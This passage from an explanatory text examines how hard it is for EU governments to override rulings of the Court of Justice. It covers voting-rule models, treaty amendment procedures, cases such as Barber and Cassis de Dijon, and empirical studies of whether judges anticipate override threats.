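Actual members may fail to reach such a deal. The state at 90 may care much more about the treaty than the others. If a point is worth more than €3 million to it, the four winners can no longer afford to compensate it for a cut to 40. Unanimity also lets a state that would lose from the cut hold out for more than its loss, and lets states that would gain hold out for payment too. As Scharpf observed of compensation in general, members may also be unable to agree on what the loss is worth.

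Members can also trade across issues. Suppose the states at 60 and 90 want a common clean-up fund that the other five have refused to create. Neither the fund nor a cut in coverage can pass alone under unanimity, but a package of both can pass if each state values what it gains more than what it gives up. Members may therefore be able to change a ruling as part of a larger bargain even when they cannot change it on its own.

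Having several issues to decide affects majority rule more drastically. When members' positions fall on a single line, simple majority rule has one stable result, the middle member's preferred reading, but with two issues it usually has none. Tsebelis's *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* works through an example with seven legislators in which, for every possible policy, some majority prefers another. In such a case, a simple majority could overturn any ruling, but another majority could then overturn the replacement.

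In the same two-issue example, some policies remain safe if a change requires five or six votes. Tsebelis and Garrett note that with enough issues, there may be no safe policies under any rule except unanimity. The formula for the irreversible range is therefore most reliable under unanimity, which also protects the most rulings. For a qualified majority, it works well only if members' disagreements fall along one line.

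### Uncertainty and the cost of acting

Judges do not know exactly which reading of a treaty each government prefers. Suppose overriding a ruling on the pollution treaty takes six votes, and the judges think the state they had placed at 60 is just as likely to be at 50. A ruling at 50 is safe in either case, while a ruling at 60 has an even chance of standing. If the state is at 50, six states can cut the ruling from 60 to something between 40 and 60.

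If judges who want the broadest possible coverage expect a cut to just above 40, the two rulings give them almost the same coverage on average, so the risk to their reputation would make them choose 50. If they expect a cut only to 50, the bolder ruling gives them 55 on average and may be worth the risk, so uncertainty does not always make a court cautious.

Courts sometimes misjudge how governments will react to their rulings. As evidence, Tsebelis and Garrett cite the Barber protocol, which EU governments attached to the Maastricht Treaty to counter a European Court of Justice decision.

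An override also takes time and political effort, especially if it requires a conference to revise a treaty. Suppose an override needs only five votes and the court rules at 52, just outside the range of 30 to 50. The state at 50 gains at most two points from a correction. If it considers the effort of negotiating as bad as losing three points, it will not take part, and the ruling stands.

A ruling outside the range can therefore be overridden, but it won't necessarily be. Tsebelis predicts from this that constitutional amendments should be consistently rare where the amendment rules are strict, but common in some countries and rare in others where the rules are lenient. Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, acknowledges that some recent statistical studies found that amendment rules do not matter at all, but he attributes this finding to their choice of variables and their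 methods.

### Who votes and who writes the proposal

The threshold written in a treaty can differ from the one members face in practice. Some rules require a majority of all members, not only of those present. If a third of the members are absent, an override needs more than three-quarters of those who attend. A member that opposes every override on principle also raises the threshold for the others. If an override requires five of seven votes and one state always votes no, five of the other six must vote yes.

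The right to make proposals matters whenever more than one change could pass. Under the five-vote rule, the states in the pollution example would accept any replacement for 60 that lies between 40 and 60. If one state writes the proposal and the others can only accept or reject it, the state at 10 would propose something just above 40, while the state at 50 would propose 50.

A body that likes the ruling could use the same right to preserve most of it. Under one EU procedure that Tsebelis and Garrett describe, a qualified majority of governments can accept a Commission proposal, but they can amend it only unanimously. Suppose the Commission favours the ruling at 60 and proposes 59. Five states prefer 59 to 60, but the states at 60 and 90 will block any amendment that goes lower, so the correction changes almost nothing. Tsebelis and Garrett say the Commission must make a proposal when the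 governments request one, so on their account it can weaken a correction but cannot prevent a vote.

Another body may have to approve the override. If any change needs the agreement of both five of the seven states and a parliament whose decisive member prefers 70, the irreversible range grows from 30–50 to 30–70, and the ruling at 60 again cannot be overridden. Tsebelis and Garrett expected the EU court to gain freedom in this way when the European Parliament became an equal partner in much of the EU's law-making, as long as the Parliament and the governments continued to want different things.

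Adding an alternative way to override rulings can shrink the range of rulings that stand. If the seven states can either amend the treaty unanimously or adopt a binding interpretation with five votes, a ruling stands only if it would survive both procedures. The range is then 30 to 50, the same as if the five-vote procedure were the only one. Tsebelis's chapter states the general rule that an extra approval requirement can never shrink the range and an extra route to change can never enlarge it.

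### When the adjudicator reverses itself

The adjudicator can change a ruling inside the irreversible range even though the members cannot. Suppose three judges decide the pollution case by majority, and their favourite readings are 35, 60 and 80. They settle on 60, the middle judge's position. That judge then retires, and the successor prefers 20. The judge at 35 is now in the middle, so the court can narrow the treaty to 35 in the next case. If an override requires unanimity, the states at 60 and 90 cannot restore the broader reading, because 35 also lies inside the range.

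Members that dislike a ruling may therefore find it easier to appoint different judges than to override the existing ones. In Tsebelis and Garrett's model, the governments choose the judges but cannot remove them during their terms. EU judges serve renewable six-year terms, and Tsebelis and Garrett doubt that the threat of losing reappointment constrains the judges much. How much new appointments help depends on how many members must approve them. If approval must also be unanimous, a member that likes the ruling can block any candidate who seems likely to reverse it.

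## What it takes to reverse the EU Court of Justice

A ruling of the EU Court of Justice is harder to override when it rests on the founding treaties, which governments must amend, than when it rests on a directive or regulation, which they can rewrite by qualified majority in most fields. Larsson (2020), in *Political and constitutional overrides*, cites an estimate that 66 percent of the court's cases involve no interpretation of the treaties, so governments should be able to override most rulings by rewriting legislation.

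### Amending the treaties

Article 48 of the Treaty on European Union sets out the ordinary procedure:

1. A government, the European Parliament or the Commission submits a proposal to the Council of ministers. The Council passes it to the European Council, where the heads of state or government meet.
2. The European Council consults the Parliament and the Commission, then decides by simple majority whether to examine the proposal.
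3. A convention of national parliamentarians, government leaders, members of the European Parliament and the Commission adopts a recommendation by consensus. For smaller changes, the European Council can skip this step if the Parliament consents.
4. A conference of government representatives settles the text "by common accord", so every government has to agree.
5. All 27 member states ratify the amendment under their own constitutions.

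Fourteen governments can start this procedure, but any one government can stop it at the conference. Any national parliament can stop it afterwards, as can the voters of a country that holds a referendum. If four-fifths of the states have ratified the amendment after two years and others have had difficulty ratifying it, the matter goes back to the European Council. Article 48 does not allow the European Council to bring the amendment into force without the states that have not ratified it.

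Governments can amend part of the second main treaty, the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, without a convention or conference. This simplified procedure covers the part on internal policies, including the free movement of goods and services. The European Council must still decide unanimously, and every member state must approve the result. Governments can't use the procedure to give the EU more powers, but they could use it to narrow a ruling.

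### Rewriting a directive or regulation

Overriding the Court's reading of legislation normally takes a Commission proposal and a qualified majority in the Council (15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65 percent of the EU's population). According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority* (2026), an abstention counts as a vote against, and blocking a proposal takes at least four states. The European Parliament usually has to agree as well. In fields such as taxation, the Council still decides unanimously, so the Court's reading of a tax directive is nearly as hard to override as its reading of the treaties.

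The Commission can limit how far governments correct a ruling because, under Article 293 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council can amend a Commission proposal only by unanimity. Suppose the court has ruled that a directive on package holidays covers trips of any length, and 20 governments want to exclude trips shorter than four days. The Commission agrees with the court and proposes to exclude only day trips. A qualified majority can accept this proposal, but all 27 governments would have to agree to extend the exclusion to all trips shorter than four days.

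The 20 governments can get around this rule if the Parliament supports them. Under Article 294 of the same treaty, the Parliament can propose the four-day limit as its own amendment at second reading. If the Commission objects, the Council again needs unanimity to accept the amendment. If the governments are not unanimous, the proposal goes to a conciliation committee, where negotiators for the Council and the Parliament write a joint text. Article 293 does not apply at that stage, so a qualified majority of governments is enough.

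Correcting a ruling through legislation requires the Parliament's agreement. In *Jaeger* (2003), the judges interpreted the Working Time Directive as counting all the time a doctor spends on call in a hospital as working time, even when the doctor is asleep. This was expensive for health services. Larsson reports that the Parliament blocked a proposed override, so the ruling survived even though reversing it did not require every government's consent.

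### Direct effect and supremacy

Two of the court's most important interpretations of the treaties date from the 1960s. In *Van Gend en Loos* (1963), a Dutch importer's challenge to a customs duty, the court held that individuals could rely on some treaty provisions in national courts, a principle known as direct effect. A year later, in *Costa*, it held that European law has supremacy over national law.

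The treaty also committed the member states to the free movement of goods, services, workers and capital. Scharpf (2016) argues in *De-Constitutionalization and Majority Rule* that the judges could have treated these provisions as goals for governments to pursue through legislation. Instead, direct effect and supremacy turned the provisions into rights that a company could enforce against national law.

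Before these rights existed, a government could protect a national law by vetoing a common European one. Afterward, a private litigant could challenge the national law despite the veto, and the national court could refer the question to the European judges.

This affected negotiations over equal pay, for example. The 1957 treaty required each member state to ensure equal pay for men and women, but the states did not do so for almost two decades. Martinsen and Falkner describe how the Commission used pending court cases to push the Council into adopting a directive on equal pay in 1975, warning that employers could otherwise face high costs. The following year, the judges held in the second *Defrenne* case that workers could rely on the treaty article itself, even against private employers and collective agreements. Martinsen and Falkner write that no government had imagined this in 1957.

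The doctrines of direct effect and supremacy have lasted for more than 60 years. Scharpf notes that governments never effectively challenged the court's authority and that national courts now generally accept it. The doctrines may therefore have survived as much because governments were content with them as because governments could not agree to reverse them.

### Cassis de Dijon

The court's 1979 decision in *Cassis de Dijon* had a more direct effect on bargaining. German authorities had refused to let an importer sell a French blackcurrant liqueur because it contained less alcohol than German law required. The judges held that a product lawfully made and sold in one member state should normally be allowed into the others, a principle that became known as mutual recognition. A state could still restrict such a product if necessary for a purpose such as public health or consumer protection.

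To see how the ruling changed the default condition, suppose a strict country requires products to meet a safety standard of 80 out of 100, a lenient country requires only 20, and the two are discussing a common standard of 50.

| | What the strict country must admit if talks fail | Strict country's view of 50 | Lenient country's view of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before *Cassis* | Only products that meet 80 | Worse than no agreement | Worth accepting to gain a new market |
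| After *Cassis* | Products that meet 20 | Better than no agreement | A new cost for a market that is already open |

The strict country now wants a common standard more than the lenient one does. Lenient countries also had some reason to negotiate, because their exporters could not be sure which national restrictions the judges would accept as necessary.

According to Scharpf, the Commission used *Cassis* to win support for the Single European Act and its move towards majority voting. Even governments that were not especially keen on free markets came to prefer common basic standards to the uncertainties of mutual recognition, which helped persuade them to give up vetoes over future legislation. But the ruling interpreted the treaty, so a government that wanted to exclude such products again would still have needed the consent of the countries that made them.

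### Removing national rules and agreeing on common ones

*Cassis* also illustrates Scharpf's asymmetry between removing national rules, which the court can do alone, and agreeing on common ones. Scharpf (2017) argues in *Towards a more democratic Europe* that this asymmetry affects some countries much more than others. Countries with extensive public services and strong collective bargaining have more rules that limit competition, and therefore more that the court might strike down. Their systems also differ from each other, because they came out of different political conflicts, so these countries may be unable to agree on a common European system even if they all want protection from the court.

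In *Laval* (2007), the Court held that a Swedish union could not use industrial action to demand more than minimum pay for workers whom a Latvian company had sent to Sweden. Sweden leaves wages to collective agreements, whereas many other member states set a minimum wage by law. Neither system would be easy to adopt across the whole EU.

Governments have sometimes tried to protect their national systems by unanimously adopting treaty amendments that limit the EU's powers in education, health care and industrial relations. Scharpf finds that these clauses did not stop the court. The standard legal argument is that a state must respect people's rights under the treaties even when it uses powers that belong to it alone. The clauses restricted what the EU could legislate on, but they did not change the free-movement rights that the judges were interpreting. Even a unanimous amendment therefore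 cannot override the court's reading of the treaties unless it addresses that reading directly.

Scharpf acknowledges that the judges accept some national restrictions as proportionate. He also notes that governments across the developed world were liberalising their economies from the 1980s, so the court cannot have caused all the changes he describes. But he thinks its rulings made liberalisation easier to impose on countries that resisted it.

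### The Barber Protocol and two other treaty changes

Governments have amended the treaties in response to the Court's rulings at least three times, by Larsson's count. The best-known case began when Douglas Barber's employer made him redundant at 52. Under the company's pension scheme, a woman of that age would have received a pension immediately, but a man had to be at least 55. In May 1990 the Court held that a pension from an employer's scheme counts as pay, so the treaty's rule on equal pay applied and the scheme could not set different ages for men and women.

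Pension funds had planned on the assumption that different ages were legal, so the judges ruled out most claims for the period before the judgment. But they left unclear what this meant for people who retired later. A man retiring in 2000 might be able to claim equal treatment for his whole career, or only for the years he had worked since May 1990. The first reading would have cost pension funds far more.

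Governments chose the second reading in the Barber Protocol, attached to the Maastricht Treaty. A man who had worked from 1980 to 2000 could claim equal treatment for roughly the second half of his career. The protocol made an exception for people who had started legal proceedings before the judgment. It did not change the principle that employers' pensions count as pay, or the requirement of equal treatment for later periods of work. In October 1993, a few weeks before the Maastricht Treaty took effect, the judges adopted the same time limit in *Ten Oever*.

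Barber is a limited counterexample to the claim that governments cannot reverse the Court's readings of the treaties. The governments acted unanimously and probably saved pension funds a great deal of money. But they were settling a question the judges had left open, and they were already negotiating a new treaty, so they did not have to start the amendment procedure just for this.

The other two changes were also narrow. In *Grogan* (1991), the judges held that abortion could count as a service under the treaties, and another Maastricht protocol protected Ireland's constitutional ban from the EU treaties. In *Kalanke* (1995), they ruled against a German programme that favoured women in employment, and the Amsterdam Treaty later explicitly allowed such programmes. Like the first change, both were part of wider treaty revisions. None of the three changed direct effect or supremacy.

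### Larsson's study of 27 contested rulings

Scholars disagree about how often EU governments override the court, partly because they define "override" differently. Larsson distinguishes political from constitutional overrides. A political override is legislation or a treaty change that materially alters a ruling's effect on policy. A constitutional override also contests and revises the court's mandate, for example by removing a subject from its jurisdiction. Larsson classes the treaty changes after *Barber* and *Kalanke* as political. The protocol after *Grogan* might count as constitutional, because it limited the reach of EU law on one subject in one country.

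To find out how often overrides happen, he looked at the rulings most likely to provoke them. In a dataset of decisions from 1997 to 2008, he found 27 cases in which the court ruled for further integration after governments holding at least 30 percent of the Council's votes had argued against it. By his definition, legislation later overrode seven of these rulings. He sorted the overrides by how a person in the plaintiff's position would fare under the new rules.

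| Ruling | What the judges decided | What later legislation did | Type of override |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Grzelczyk* (2001) | Students from other EU states could claim social support | Let states refuse it to students without permanent residence | Nullification |
| *Bidar* (2005) | The same principle covered support for students in Britain | The same directive let states refuse it | Nullification |
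| *Watts* (2006) | Patients could claim the full cost of some hospital care abroad | Capped payments at the cost of treatment at home and allowed budgetary limits | Nullification |
| *Laval* (2007) | Unions could not use industrial action to demand more than minimum pay for posted workers | Replaced "minimum rates of pay" with "remuneration" but left other issues alone | Modification |
| *Kreil* (2000) | Germany could not exclude women from the military | Exempted armed forces from rules on age discrimination | Insulation of a related field |
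| *SECAP* (2008) | Italy could not automatically exclude very low bids for public works | Gave social and environmental concerns more weight in choosing bids | Insulation of a related field |
| *Ninni-Orasche* (2003) | A very short job could give someone the rights of an EU worker | Restricted those rights for people who had worked less than a year | Plaintiff worse off than before the ruling |

Seven out of 27 is about a quarter, but the proportion is probably lower among all the court's rulings, because Larsson chose those with the most opposition. His definition of an override is also broad. It includes the exemption that followed *Kreil*, even though that did not allow Germany to exclude women from the military again. If an override must replace or cancel the court's interpretation, the two insulation cases do not count, which leaves five. *Bidar* is also doubtful, because governments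 and the Parliament had adopted the directive in 2004, the year before the judgment.

Larsson found no constitutional overrides among the 27 cases. He concludes that governments can and do change the policy results of the court's rulings, but have not taken away its authority to rule. Davies, one of the scholars he discusses, would not call most of these changes overrides. In Davies's view, legislators who accept the court's reading of the treaties and adjust legislation around it are only correcting the legislation.

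Some of the overrides even involved readings of the treaties. Legislation ranks below the treaties, yet a directive changed the result of *Grzelczyk* and *Bidar*, which rested on the treaties' rules against discrimination. Larsson explains that the judges have often interpreted the treaties differently where EU legislation covers the same matter. Several of the overrides later came before the court, which did not strike them down for violating the treaties.

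The distinction between the Court's interpretations of the treaties and its interpretations of legislation is therefore less strict in practice than in the formal rules. Governments can sometimes change the effect of a treaty interpretation by passing new legislation with a qualified majority, but only if the judges accept it. If the judges refuse, the governments need a treaty amendment.

### The court-decision trap

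Martinsen and Falkner use the idea of a court-decision trap to explain what can happen when governments do not get that amendment. As further rulings follow, governments stop trying to keep the subject out of EU law and negotiate the details instead. They end up writing principles they originally opposed into legislation.

Their main example is health care, which governments had regarded as a national responsibility. In 1998 the judges decided two cases from Luxembourg, *Decker* and *Kohll*, about spectacles and dental treatment that patients had obtained abroad. They held that the internal market rules applied to health care and that Luxembourg could not require patients to get permission in advance. The German health minister, Horst Seehofer, called the case law revolutionary. There were calls for a treaty amendment to exclude health care from the market rules, but governments did not adopt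 one when they negotiated the Treaty of Nice.

Many governments hoped that the rulings would apply only to systems like Luxembourg's, in which patients pay first and claim the money back. The judges then extended them step by step:

- In 2001 they applied the market rules to hospital care and to systems that provide treatment directly. A state could require permission for hospital treatment abroad, but could not refuse it if the patient faced undue delay at home.
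- In the next Dutch case, *Müller-Fauré and Van Riet*, they held that patients did not need permission for treatment outside hospital. The home system had to reimburse them up to what the treatment would have cost there.
- In 2006, in *Watts*, they included tax-funded systems such as Britain's National Health Service.
- In 2007 they ruled that Greece could not refuse to pay for treatment abroad simply because it took place in a private hospital.

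Only two or three governments at first supported the Commission's proposal for a directive on cross-border care. But rejecting it would no longer keep health care out of the internal market, and would leave the judges to work out the rules case by case. John Bowis, who was responsible for the proposal in the European Parliament, argued that lawyers had been deciding policy on patient mobility for ten years because politicians had failed to do so. By December 2009 a majority of governments accepted the need for legislation, although ten of them still blocked the compromise text.

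In 2011, the EU adopted a directive that wrote into legislation the court's general principle that patients could seek treatment abroad at their home system's expense. As Larsson shows, the directive also reversed some of what *Watts* had given patients. A patient whose treatment cost more abroad than at home would have to pay the difference, and governments gained more room to restrict reimbursement for budgetary reasons.

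Martinsen and Falkner present health care as a subject on which the court overruled every government. Larsson's account of *Watts* suggests that governments disagreed more by 2006. Britain, Ireland and Finland argued against a duty to fund hospital care abroad, but France and Belgium supported one, and either could have vetoed an amendment to remove it. In 1998, governments may have been able to agree on an amendment, but Martinsen and Falkner say that governments did not make it a priority. We therefore can't conclude from health care that the unanimity rule stopped governments from reversing the court.

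A legislative override can also lose its effect later, as one did for welfare benefits for people with little income. From the 1970s onwards, the judges increasingly let people keep these benefits after moving to another member state. In 1992 governments unanimously adopted a regulation that let states list benefits that people could not take abroad. Martinsen and Falkner describe how the judges at first accepted this, in cases from 1997 and 1998. But in 2001 the judges held that Austria and Luxembourg had each listed a benefit wrongly. The Commission used the new rulings to press for a shorter list, and in 2005 the legislators removed about 40 benefits. Two years later the judges removed several more, over objections from Britain, Finland and Sweden. A treaty amendment would have bound the judges, but governments had reached unanimity only on legislation.

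### Current proposals to change the voting rules

Recent debate about EU vetoes has mostly concerned foreign policy and enlargement. Ten governments had endorsed majority voting in foreign policy by late 2025, according to *Unlock the veto deadlock to secure Europe's enlargement*, an opinion piece in The Brussels Times. In September 2026, 11 governments asked the EU's foreign policy chief to consider ways to limit vetoes in that field, according to Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană pregătește UE pentru o Uniune extinsă cu 30+ membri*.

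In October 2026 the Commission presented its own plans for a larger EU. It concluded that the existing treaties can accommodate more members, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members*. But it wants more majority voting. Interfax-Ukraine's *European Commission proposes majority voting in EU on sanctions* reports that the Commission will continue to promote "passerelle clauses" for sanctions, tax fraud and fiscal measures in energy policy.

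A passerelle clause lets the European Council move a field from unanimity to qualified-majority voting without amending the treaties. Under Article 48, the European Council must make this decision unanimously, the European Parliament must consent, and any national parliament can stop it by objecting within six months. If the EU used such a clause for legislation on tax fraud, governments could correct the court's reading of that legislation more easily. The threshold for overriding the court's reading of the treaties would stay the same, and enlargement could make it harder to meet, since every new member would also have to agree to amendments.

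The European Parliament (2023) has proposed more extensive changes, including changes to Article 48 itself. A revised treaty would take effect once four-fifths of the member states (22 of 27) had ratified it. The proposals are inconsistent on this point, because they keep the sentence in Article 48 that requires every state to ratify an amendment. They also keep the requirement that all governments agree on the text at the conference, so a government that preferred the court's reading could still block an amendment even if four-fifths were enough for ratification. The change would help mainly when all the governments had agreed but a few national parliaments or electorates had not.

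The Parliament would also make its own consent necessary for treaty amendments, adding another possible veto. Its proposals would make it easier to override the Court's interpretations of legislation, because more fields would move to majority voting and the Parliament could propose changes to EU laws itself, so governments would not have to persuade the Commission first. All of these reforms would have to go through Article 48 in its present form.

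Neither the Commission's plans nor the Parliament's proposals would let a majority of governments override the court's reading of the treaties. Scharpf's 2016 proposal comes closer. Under it, the EU's legislature, rather than its court, would decide by simple majority which national rules obstruct the common market, and states that disagreed could opt out. A majority could then replace a reading like the one in *Cassis*. However, this system would require a treaty amendment, which governments that benefit from the court's present readings could veto.

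## Whether judges adjust their rulings to the threat of override

EU governments rarely override the Court of Justice. This may be because overriding it is so difficult that the judges can ignore the possibility, or because the judges, as in the voting model, avoid rulings that governments would reverse. The number of overrides therefore can't show whether the threat of override influences judges.

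Researchers cannot observe how judges would have ruled without the threat of override, but they can compare cases in which many governments opposed a reading of the law with cases in which few did. If judges fear an override, they should adopt a reading less often when more governments oppose it.

### What governments tell the court

Most of the evidence comes from preliminary references, in which a national court asks the EU court how to interpret European law. Every member government may submit written "observations" arguing for a particular answer, even in cases from other countries. From these, researchers can see what governments wanted before the judges decided.

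The court treats the observations as the governments' property and did not release them to researchers. But until 2012 the judge in charge of a case usually summarised them in a Report for the Hearing. The court published these reports until 1993 and then supplied them only on request, in the language of the case.

A team at the University of Gothenburg found the later reports in the archive of the Swedish Foreign Ministry. The team requested reports for 1,896 cases from 1997 to 2008 and coded 1,593 of them (Naurin, Cramér and colleagues 2013, *Coding observations of the Member States and judgments of the Court*). Most of the others had no report because the court had held no oral hearing. Cases without a hearing became more common over time, and made up 51 of the 208 cases from 2008. The parties were probably more likely to want a hearing when a lot was at stake, so the data may over-represent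 important cases.

The team divided the cases into 3,845 legal issues. For each issue, law graduates recorded whether a position would restrict national autonomy ("More Europe") or preserve it. *See You in Luxembourg?* (Cramér, Larsson and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of *Deutsche Shell* (2008), about a German company that had lost money on the exchange rate when it brought capital back from Italy. The German tax authorities refused to take the loss into account, and the German and Dutch governments argued that the treaty allowed this. The Commission disagreed, as did the Advocate General, a member of the court who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide. The judges also ruled against Germany, so the law graduates recorded the ruling as "More Europe".

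A second coder repeated the work on a sample of 91 issues, and the two coders agreed on this classification 83 percent of the time. In most disagreements, one coder had found the position ambiguous. The coders directly contradicted each other only about 2 percent of the time.

### Separating politics from legal merit

Suppose the judges adopt "More Europe" readings less often when many governments object. They may be afraid of the governments, but governments may also object more often when the legal argument for the reading is weak.

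A hypothetical set of 200 issues shows how misleading this can be. The legal argument for "More Europe" is strong in 100 and weak in the other 100. The judges care only about the law and adopt the "More Europe" reading in 80 percent of the strong cases and 30 percent of the weak ones. Many governments object in 20 of the strong cases and 70 of the weak ones.

| | Strong legal argument | Weak legal argument | Share of "More Europe" rulings |
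|---|---|---|---|
| Many governments object | 20 issues, 16 such rulings | 70 issues, 21 such rulings | 37 of 90, or 41% |
| Few governments object | 80 issues, 64 such rulings | 30 issues, 9 such rulings | 73 of 110, or 66% |

Within each column, the judges rule the same way whether or not governments object. They appear to give way to governments only when the columns are combined, where opposition goes with a fall of 25 percentage points.

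Researchers therefore need a separate measure of how good the legal argument is. In a 2012 paper, Larsson and Naurin, two members of the Gothenburg team, used the Advocate General's position as this measure. They still found that the governments' observations had a substantial effect on rulings, according to *The European Court of Justice as a political actor and arena*, a summary by the research funder Riksbankens Jubileumsfond.

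The Advocate General is a reasonable but imperfect guide to the law. Advocates General also read the governments' observations, so if governments influence them, this method underestimates the governments' total influence. If an Advocate General misses a good legal point that several governments make, the judges' response to that point can look like a response to political pressure.

### The dispute over Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla's findings

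Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla (2008), in *Judicial Behavior under Political Constraints*, examined the threat of override and the threat of non-compliance, in which a single government refuses to carry out a ruling. Using cases from 1987 to 1997, they tested whether the governments' positions predicted rulings for the plaintiff, the party that had brought the original case in the national court. They concluded that governments' preferences had a systematic and substantial effect on rulings.

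The Gothenburg team found that these data omit some observations from the later years. The court had stopped publishing the Reports for the Hearing, so for 1994 to 1997 Carrubba and colleagues used only the observations mentioned in judgments and Advocates General's opinions. Judges choose which observations to mention, and Naurin and colleagues think judges are more likely to mention those they agree with. For 60 questions from 1995, the Swedish archive contained 155 observations, of which the earlier dataset had only 97.

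Such a gap could make governments look more influential than they were. Suppose governments submit ten observations and the judges agree with five. If the judgment mentions four of those five but only two of the others, a researcher who relies on it will calculate an agreement rate of four in six, or 67 percent, instead of 50 percent. The problem does not affect the cases from before 1994. The Gothenburg researchers also found a link between observations and rulings in their own, more complete data, so the missing observations probably don't explain the whole result.

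In *The European Court of Justice, State Noncompliance, and the Politics of Override*, the political scientists Stone Sweet and Brunell (2012) analysed the same data as Carrubba and colleagues and reached the opposite conclusion. They argue that an override is too unlikely to constrain the judges, and that non-compliance makes the court more active. The second claim is plausible because a government that ignores European law gives individuals and companies a reason to sue, which brings the court more cases. In *Understanding the Role of the European Court of Justice in European Integration*, Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla (2012) replied that the data did not support these claims.

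Even if governments' positions predict rulings, fear of an override is only one possible reason. Cramér and colleagues suggest that the link may partly reflect a dialogue in which governments contribute useful arguments, and partly a strategic game. These explanations have different implications for the override threshold.

| Why judges might follow governments | Whose position should matter most | What a higher override threshold should do |
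|---|---|---|
| Governments persuade them | Any government with a good argument | Nothing |
| They fear non-compliance | Governments that would have to change their laws or practices | Little or nothing |
| They fear an override | Groups large enough to change the law | Weaken the link |

If judges fear an override, governments should have more influence over how judges interpret legislation that governments can change by qualified majority than over how they interpret the treaties. If governments have the same influence over both, persuasion or fear of non-compliance better explains that influence.

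### Judges who do not know what governments will do

Stone Sweet and Brunell's objection is strongest if judges know that an override will not happen. Larsson and Naurin (2016), in *Judicial Independence and Political Uncertainty*, point out that judges have to guess whether one will. Cautious judges will therefore look for signs of how governments might react, and the observations provide some. A judge who reads strong objections from ten governments may prefer a safer ruling even without thinking an override is likely.

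Judges can also misjudge the risk of an override, so even those who try to avoid overrides may sometimes face one. Such misjudgements could explain some of the seven overrides that Larsson counted among 27 contested rulings. Judges may also give way to governments that would never have agreed on an override. For this reason, Larsson and Naurin call the threat of override a fairly blunt way to balance a court's independence and accountability.

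The Gothenburg data show a strong correlation between the political signals the court received and its rulings. The study using these data concludes that legal merit does not fully explain the pattern and that it fits the override mechanism. This is better evidence than the 2008 study provided, because the observations are more complete and the coding shows whether each actor wanted more integration or less. But the evidence is still correlational, because governments did not submit their observations at random and no statistical control can capture everything that makes a legal argument convincing.

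Cramér and colleagues found that the court and the Commission usually favoured more integration than the governments did, so the correlation does not mean that the judges simply obey the governments. Opposition from governments may make the judges less willing to extend European law, even though on the whole they extend it further than those governments would like.

### Majoritarian and minoritarian activism

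Stone Sweet and Brunell offer another explanation for why rulings often match what many governments want. In *Trustee Courts and the Judicialization of International Regimes* (2013), they describe the EU court as a "trustee court", which has the final say on what the agreement means, whose jurisdiction states cannot refuse, and whose important rulings states find almost impossible to reverse in practice. They put the WTO's adjudicators in the same category, along with the European Court of Human Rights, a separate court that applies the European Convention on Human Rights.

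In an earlier version, *Trustee Courts and the Evolution of International Regimes* (2012), Stone Sweet and Brunell tested the idea on some of the most politically sensitive cases in each system, in which a state claims that protecting a public interest requires an exemption from its obligations. They found that all three courts tended to adopt rules that had broad support among states but that the states would not have adopted themselves under a unanimity rule, a pattern they call "majoritarian activism".

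Suppose 22 of the EU's 27 member states let opticians sell contact lenses online and five ban it to protect people's eyesight. If a common rule allowing online sales required unanimity, any of the five could block it. The court could instead rule that the bans are unnecessary restrictions on trade. If that ruling rested on the treaty, any of the 22 could then block its reversal.

On this account, the judges stay close to the majority because doing so helps them develop the law without losing legitimacy. Governments' positions could therefore predict rulings even if no judge worried about an override. But Stone Sweet and Brunell also think that staying close to the majority makes attempts to limit the court's authority unlikely or ineffective. If judges do so partly for that reason, they are still anticipating a political reaction, though a less specific one than the reversal of a particular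 ruling.

Larsson's dissertation, *Minoritarian Activism* (2016), argues that the court can rule against most governments if a minority of them supports it. He thinks the court became powerful because governments disagreed on most of the important questions, not because it was insulated from political pressure. The most important division he finds is between countries with liberal market economies and those with social market economies. He expects more attempts to limit the court's rulings or powers when governments are more united against it.

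The two accounts agree about many rulings and differ mainly about those that only a minority of governments supports.

| Governments that support a ruling | Stone Sweet and Brunell's account | Larsson's account |
|---|---|---|
| 22 of 27 | The kind of ruling they expect | The court has more support than it needs |
| 8 of 27 | Lacks the broad support they describe | The court can make the ruling if the eight can protect it |
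| None | Lacks the broad support they describe | The risk of a political reaction is highest |

Larsson's account fits the voting model more closely. If the ruling interprets a directive, the eight governments can prevent a qualified majority for changing it if they represent more than 35 percent of the EU's population. If the ruling interprets the treaty, any one of them can block the change.

The finding that the court favours more integration than governments do seems to support Larsson, but governments may be more likely to write to the court when a case threatens one of their own laws. In the contact lens example, the five countries with a ban might all object while the other 22 do not write. The observations would then all oppose a ruling that matches what most states already do. Researchers who count observations could conclude that the court is defying governments, even though a comparison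 of national practice would show it following the majority.

### How well observations measure preferences

Britain, the most active government in the Gothenburg data, submitted observations on only 1,261 of the 3,845 legal issues, about a third. Smaller and newer member states were generally the least active. A government may be silent because it agrees with the likely outcome, does not care about it or has too few lawyers to follow every case.

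Not knowing the silent governments' positions matters most when an override needs unanimity. If 10 governments object to a reading of the treaty and 17 write nothing, researchers can't tell whether any of the 17 would veto a reversal.

Even a government that submits an observation may not want an override. It might argue for a narrow reading to protect one of its own tax rules, yet prefer to keep the ruling once it sees that other countries must also change their taxes. An observation also concerns what the existing law means, whereas an override requires governments to agree on what the law should say instead.

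The results for individual governments also depend on which cases they choose. Sweden submitted the fewest observations of any country that was a member throughout the period, but had the most success. Cramér and colleagues conclude that it wasted opportunities to influence the court. That may be right, but Sweden may also have submitted observations mainly when it had a strong case, and might have lost more often if it had submitted more.

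These weaknesses are less serious when testing whether judges respond to political signals, because the judges read the same observations and face the same uncertainty about governments that stay silent. Observations are therefore a good measure of what governments tell the court, but a much weaker measure of how they would vote on an override.

### Research since 2016

Later researchers have paid more attention to how judges write a ruling, as well as to which side wins. In the conference paper *Judicious judging*, Hermansen and Šadl (2022) studied all 880 preliminary references on the free movement of people between 1963 and 2017. They measured each ruling's "legal ambit", meaning how widely and on what terms European law would apply as a result.

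Hermansen and Šadl's findings are difficult to reconcile with the override theory. If judges fear only an override, they should be bolder when governments disagree, because divided governments are less able to reverse a ruling. Yet rulings became narrower as support for European integration became more divided, both within and among member states. The court also used larger panels of judges more often, which Hermansen and Šadl interpret as an attempt to strengthen its authority. When governments paid more attention to a question but were less divided over it, rulings became broader.

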